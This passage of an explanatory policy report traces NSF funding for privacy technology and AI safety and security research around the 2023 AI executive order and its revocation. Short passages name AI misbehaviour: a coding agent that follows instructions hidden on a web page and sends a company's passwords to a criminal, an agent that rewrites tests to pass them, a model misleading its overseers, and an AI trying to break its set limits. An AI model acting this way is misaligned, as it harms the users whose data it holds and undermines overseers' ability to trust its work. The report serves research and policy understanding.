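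Universities that apply together can each receive a separate grant. If each lead investigator received one, the ten projects come to 17 grants, which is closer to the 26 awards NSF planned. However, the plan works out to about $885,000 per award, a typical budget for a whole project, so the 26 were almost certainly projects. Funding is a clearer comparison, and NSF awarded 45 percent of the money it had planned.

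It gave no reason for the difference. Under the solicitation, both figures depended on the quality of the proposals and the availability of funds, and either could have fallen short. Track 1 accounts for ten of the 16 missing projects, perhaps because it drew too few good proposals. Or the budget may have been tight, and the companies' money, offered mainly for the other tracks, sustained those tracks. The number of proposals and the size of the partners' contributions would help show which explanation is right, but neither is public. The revocation is a less convincing cause, because an agency that wanted to distance itself from the order could have canceled the competition.

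### A testbed and a traffic project

TEPPIT, a testbed at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, comes closest to what the order asked for. NSF gave the institute just over $1 million for it. According to Gruet's *From Cancer Research to Smart Cities*, an organization often cannot tell how well a technique would protect its data in a particular application, or how much accuracy it would lose. TEPPIT is meant to let researchers and companies run competing techniques on the same task and compare the results. The institute's *TEPPIT* also lists vulnerability and threat analysis among the testbed's functions. The team is building the testbed on SPHERE, an existing cybersecurity research facility, which should make the tests more realistic than a small laboratory setup.

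Gruet gives the project's start date as 1 September 2024. That is almost certainly a mistake, because it falls before the deadline for proposals.

Two other Track 3 projects include testbeds. FLTest, led from Amherst, offers standard tests for federated learning. According to NSF's award record, organizations without such tests "cannot verify that their privacy protections work as intended". Cornell's project is for dairy farming. The National Agricultural Library's *Privacy-Preserving Dairy-Digitalization with Federated Learning* describes a plan to train models of cows and herds on farms in Europe and the United States, so that farmers can try out a management strategy on a computer first. All three serve the part of the order's testbed clause that concerns PETs. None was available by NIST's deadline of 26 July 2024, when NSF was still waiting for proposals.

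The transportation project has the clearest connection to a government agency. Its website, *A Holistic Privacy Preserving Collaborative Data Sharing System for Intelligent Transportation*, is labeled "NSF/FHWA", and the data the project covers include recordings from sensors inside cars, which FHWA had asked for in the solicitation. Such data are hard to make anonymous because a series of GPS positions without a name still shows where a car is parked overnight, usually at the driver's home.

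The four universities plan a platform that recommends a suitable privacy technique for each dataset, checks whether the protection meets formal guarantees and lets agencies, companies and researchers exchange the data. They intend to test it on real traffic data. Their website lists one publication, a 2025 paper on differential privacy in deep learning. According to NSF's record, one of the four grants, worth $232,000, has a start date of 1 October 2025, so the researchers probably did most of the work for that paper before then.

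The order asked NSF to favor research that encourages the adoption of PETs "for agencies' use". The transportation project fits that description well. Most of the others would most obviously serve hospitals, farms, network operators or other researchers, although agencies could also adopt the general tools, such as Harvard's software or the testbeds.

### No second competition so far

NSF has marked the program's funding page, *Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice (PDaSP)*, as archived. The solicitation had only one deadline, so the archiving alone does not mean NSF canceled the program. NSF called the ten awards "inaugural", which suggests that it intended to make more, but it lists no second call for proposals. The archived page still describes PDaSP as "aligned with a recent executive order on AI", and so did the program's website in June 2026, seventeen months after the order's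 revocation.

NSF had planned a kick-off meeting for grantees in fall 2025 and annual meetings after that. Gruet reports that the kick-off took place online but doesn't give a date. The Information Sciences Institute organized it as part of its second role, which is to coordinate the ten teams and connect them with companies and agencies that might use their work.

The grants have outlasted the order. NSF's record for the MIT project lists $760,000 for January 2026 to September 2027, and the auditing and transportation grants run until September 2028. NSF also continues to fund privacy technology outside this group. In September 2026 it awarded $5 million to San Diego State University, Arizona State University and the University of Utah for privacy-enhancing cybersecurity infrastructure, according to *NSF awards $5M across three institutions to enhance data protection for users* (Quintana,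 2026). That is more than three times the largest budget PDaSP allowed for a project, so the money very likely came from another program.

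## AI safety and security research before and after the revocation

The order directed NSF to fund a privacy network but gave it no comparable task on making AI systems safe or secure. The closest was a supporting role in NIST's testbeds. NSF still funded research on AI safety and security through SaTC and a small AI safety program, and some of the computing power and institutes that the order required also supported this research. Most of this work was under way before Biden signed the order.

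### SaTC's AI topics

In NSF 24-504, NSF added the security of generative AI to SaTC's topics, along with quantum computing, open-source software and supply chains. GrantExec's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace*, a commercial listing, lists 31 October 2023, the day after the order, as the opening date for applications. This is the earliest known date for the solicitation. NSF could hardly have written such a long document in a day, and its previous SaTC call had expired on 29 September, so a new one was due anyway. NSF may also have posted the solicitation before then, because commercial listings can lag. HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, for example, listed another NSF program three weeks after NSF posted it.

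Neither NSF 24-504 nor its successor, SaTC 2.0, mentions Biden's AI order. The only executive order in either text concerns buying American goods. SaTC 2.0 has one indirect link to the AI order, the NAIRR pilot, which the order had required and which NSF added to the research facilities that applicants may use.

The AI topic in NSF 24-504 already covered attacks on models during training and use, leaks of training data, methods for auditing models, and the interpretability and fairness of algorithms. For generative AI, NSF wanted research on how to secure the systems, how attackers might use them, and how they could help defenders.

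A simple example shows why attacks on models are a research problem of their own. Suppose a camera system scores a picture by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results, and it raises an alarm if the total is above zero. An attacker changes every pixel by a tiny amount δ, each in the direction that lowers the score. The total then falls by

δ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.02 (ignoring signs) and a change of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score falls by 0.01 × 200 = 2. A clear alarm at 1.5 becomes −0.5, although a person would see no difference in the picture. Modern models are far more complicated, but many have the same weakness, because a great number of tiny changes can add up to a large one.

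In SaTC 2.0, NSF gave AI a more prominent place and planned to spend less.

| | NSF 24-504 | SaTC 2.0 (NSF 25-515) |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known date | 31 October 2023 | 6 December 2024 |
| Place of AI | One of 16 research topics | One of five broad topics |
| Planned funding per year | $69 million | $60 million |
| Planned awards | 90 (75 in the breakdown) | 75 |
| Largest research grant | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
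| Directorates | Five | Four, without Engineering |

The new topic, "cybersecurity and artificial intelligence", covers AI both as a threat to security and as a means of improving it. NSF's examples include attacks on AI systems, criminals' use of AI against people, AI that detects attacks, and privacy-preserving machine learning. The examples no longer include interpretability, auditing and fairness, but NSF has not necessarily excluded them, since the new topic descriptions are much shorter and applicants may go beyond them.

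The order probably did not cause this redesign either. NSF drew on a vision statement that security researchers published in August 2023, almost three months before the order, and on federal strategies for cybersecurity, privacy and AI.

The fall in planned funding may also have an earlier cause. NSF's call for 2021 to 2023 planned $69 million for 45 small awards, 30 medium ones and 15 for education. These add up to 90 awards and, at maximum size with $400,000 for each education project, would cost exactly $69 million. So in NSF 24-504 the agency very likely reduced the numbers of small and medium awards but left the old totals in place by mistake. If so, it was already planning for 75 awards in 2023, and the $60 million in SaTC 2.0 adjusted the budget to match. The departure of the Engineering directorate could also explain some of the difference, although hardware security remains eligible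 without it.

### Attackers and accidents

SaTC's focus on attackers limits its use for research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In SaTC 2.0, NSF asks applicants to describe the risk, malicious intent or threat they will address. It advises applicants who study general reliability, without "malicious or deceptive threats", to try other computer science programs.

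An AI agent that writes software might read a web page on which a criminal has hidden instructions, and then send the criminal a company's passwords. Research on preventing this fits SaTC well. The agent might also learn during training that it gets a high score for passing tests, and rewrite the tests instead of fixing the software. A proposal to study this would probably belong elsewhere, because the failure comes from how the developers trained the agent, not from an attack.

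Some alignment research falls between these cases. An interpretability method that finds backdoors planted by attackers is security research, and the same method might also find harmful goals that arose by accident. A researcher could also argue that a model which misleads its overseers is a "deceptive threat" even if no human intended the deception. NSF has not ruled out that interpretation, but its definition of trust emphasizes malicious intent, so an applicant who made this argument would be taking a risk.

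NSF also tightened its position on research into attacks. In NSF 24-504, it discouraged projects that focused mainly on offensive techniques if they could harm existing systems. SaTC 2.0 excludes projects with that focus, "especially" if they could do harm. Researchers often discover a model's weaknesses by attacking it, so they now have to make defense the main part of a proposal.

### A program for safety without an attacker

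NSF had a program for the failures that SaTC leaves out, called *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. It posted the call for proposals on 27 February 2023, eight months before the order. The program supported research on AI systems that stay safe in extreme situations and on ways to monitor them for unsafe behavior, whether or not an attacker was involved. Michael Littman, an NSF official, told Federal News Network that the aim was software that "remains safe even as it continues to adapt" to new data.

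Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with risks from advanced AI, recommended $5 million for the program, a quarter of the $20 million NSF planned to spend. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, was also a partner. NSF was therefore already interested in this kind of safety before the order, but it relied partly on an outside donor to fund the work.

NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, the day after the order, on 31 October 2023. The date comes from a newsletter by NITRD (2023), the federal program that coordinates research on information technology. The teams had submitted their proposals by 26 May, so the order can have influenced at most the publicity. NSF also announced $16.3 million that day for AI research and education at minority-serving institutions, under another existing program.

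ExecutiveGov counts 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each. One approach they use is distributional reinforcement learning. An ordinary reinforcement learning system tries out actions and learns which earn the highest average reward. For example, a delivery robot might earn 10 points on a safe route. On a shortcut, it earns 12 points 99 percent of the time and loses 100 points in a crash 1 percent of the time. The shortcut's average is 0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 100 = 10.88, so a robot that considers only averages takes it. A distributional system learns how likely each result is, so its designers can forbid any route with a crash risk above, say, 0.1 percent, and the robot takes the safe route. This works only if the system estimates the probability of rare events accurately, which is difficult because it has seen few of them.

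The second deadline for proposals was 16 January 2024, eleven weeks after the order. NSF has since archived the program. Alignment researchers can still apply to NSF's general computer science programs, but they must compete with researchers from the whole field.

### Computing power, an Engine and new institutes

The order had a clearer effect on the NAIRR pilot. NSF launched it on 24 January 2024, four days before the order's deadline, with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and other partners. They could move this fast because they mostly offered existing machines, models and data. OpenAI, for example, promised up to $1 million in credits for research on the safety, evaluation and social effects of AI.

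The pilot's first call for research proposals favored work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, three adjectives taken from the order's title. It covered testing AI systems, interpretability, resistance to attacks, and ways to make models follow human values and safety rules. The call was broader than SaTC because it included alignment and did not require projects to involve an attacker. Successful applicants received computing time and access to models, but had to pay their students and staff from other sources. The first 35 projects, announced in May 2024, included work on the safety of language models.

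NSF met the requirement for a Regional Innovation Engine two months early. On 29 January 2024 it announced the first ten Engines from a competition it had started in 2022, and the White House presented one of them, for regenerative medicine in North Carolina, as the one that used AI. That Engine focuses mainly on growing and repairing human tissue and has little to do with AI safety.

The four new AI institutes also came out of a competition that NSF had already opened. In a summer 2023 newsletter, NSF invited proposals on astronomy, materials research and new methods for strengthening AI, with the first preliminary proposals due on 31 October. NSF announced two astronomy institutes in September 2024, led by Northwestern University and the University of Texas at Austin. It had announced no others when the order was revoked in January 2025, or by the order's original deadline of 22 April.

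In July 2025 NSF added an institute for materials at Cornell and one for AI assistants at Brown, and it renewed three older ones. The two additions brought the number of new institutes to four, the total set by the order, about three months late. Of the four, only the Brown institute is closely linked to trust in AI, because it studies how assistants can interact safely with people, especially in mental health. None of the four specializes in cybersecurity.

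NSF had done more on AI safety and security before the order. In May 2023 it announced seven AI institutes, funded with $140 million from NSF and its partners. One, led by the University of California, Santa Barbara, develops AI agents that defend computer networks. Another, led by the University of Maryland, studies trustworthy AI in law and society.

### Redirection or a new label

Supporters of the order could argue that it redirected NSF, and the NAIRR pilot is their best example. A task force had recommended a shared national resource in January 2023, and the pilot started a year later. Without the order's 90-day deadline, it could easily have taken several years. The order also gave NSF a theme for the pilot's first call, and the agency used that theme to direct scarce computing time toward safety research.

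A skeptic could argue that NSF mainly relabeled work it was already doing. SaTC covered attacks on AI models, the safety program had chosen its first projects or was close to doing so, and the competitions for the Engine and the institutes were open. NSF would very likely have spent most of this money the same way if Biden had never signed the order.

The skeptic is right about the grants. The deadlines also support the skeptic's view, as do the new institutes' themes, because the institute competition did not include security or accident prevention and NSF did not add them after the order. The order probably did make a difference to computing power, though it affected the resource's date and first topic more than whether the resource existed.

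### SaTC after January 2025

SaTC is still accepting proposals. *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (NSF SaTC)* (2024), the entry on the government's grants website, was current on 5 October 2026 and lists 25 January 2027 as the next target date. Researchers can apply at any time, but a proposal that misses the date may have to wait for a later review panel. Planned funding is still $60 million a year.

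Much of the wording in the Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace solicitation has not changed. It still cites Biden's 2023 strategic plan for AI research and still requires most computer science projects above $600,000 to include a plan for involving underrepresented groups, although the new administration opposes diversity programs. NSF may apply that rule differently, but it has not rewritten the program to remove Biden's policies.

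Individual SaTC grants were less secure than the program. In April 2025 NSF announced that it would end awards that no longer matched its priorities, such as those for diversity programs and misinformation research, and it canceled more than a thousand grants that spring. SaTC grants were vulnerable on both grounds because NSF had invited research in NSF 24-504 on countering false information about elections and public health, on bias in AI models, and on a more diverse cybersecurity workforce. Grants for work on attacks against AI models were at much less risk unless they also dealt with one of these subjects.

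The administration had separate directives on diversity and on what it called government censorship, and NSF could have applied them even if Biden's AI order had stayed in force. By then NSF had already moved SaTC away from misinformation, one of the disputed subjects. NSF 24-504 names misinformation under the topic "information integrity". SaTC 2.0 replaced that topic with "information ecosystems", whose examples include privacy technology and proof of where data came from.

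Congress cut NSF's funding by about 8 percent for fiscal year 2024, to $9.06 billion, while Biden was president and the order was in force. For 2026, the Trump administration requested $3.9 billion, but Congress approved $8.75 billion. A cut as large as the administration requested would have damaged AI security research far more than the loss of the order, which provided no funding.

### New tasks from the AI Action Plan

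In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, which gave NSF several tasks on AI safety that Biden's order had not. NSF is to work with the Defense Department's research agency DARPA and with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, on a program with three subjects:

- Interpretability, which means working out how a model arrives at its answers.
- Control, which means keeping an AI system within set limits even if it tries to break them.
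- Robustness against attacks such as the altered picture.

DARPA leads the program. NSF is also supposed to help organize a hackathon in which academics search AI systems for weaknesses, and to support research on how to measure and evaluate models. The plan sets no deadlines and provides no money for these tasks, so NSF has even more freedom over them than it had under the order.

The plan also keeps the NAIRR and calls for a lasting organization to run it. Later in 2025 NSF invited proposals for an operations center that would take over from the pilot. NSF chose to emphasize safety in the first call in 2024, and the center is not required to do the same.

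Both presidents' policies include testbeds, but under the Action Plan researchers would also use them to bring new AI systems to market. NSF responded to the plan with just over $2 million in planning grants for "AI-ready test beds", a joint effort of CISE and TIP. The grants pay teams to prepare, and building the test beds will require more money.
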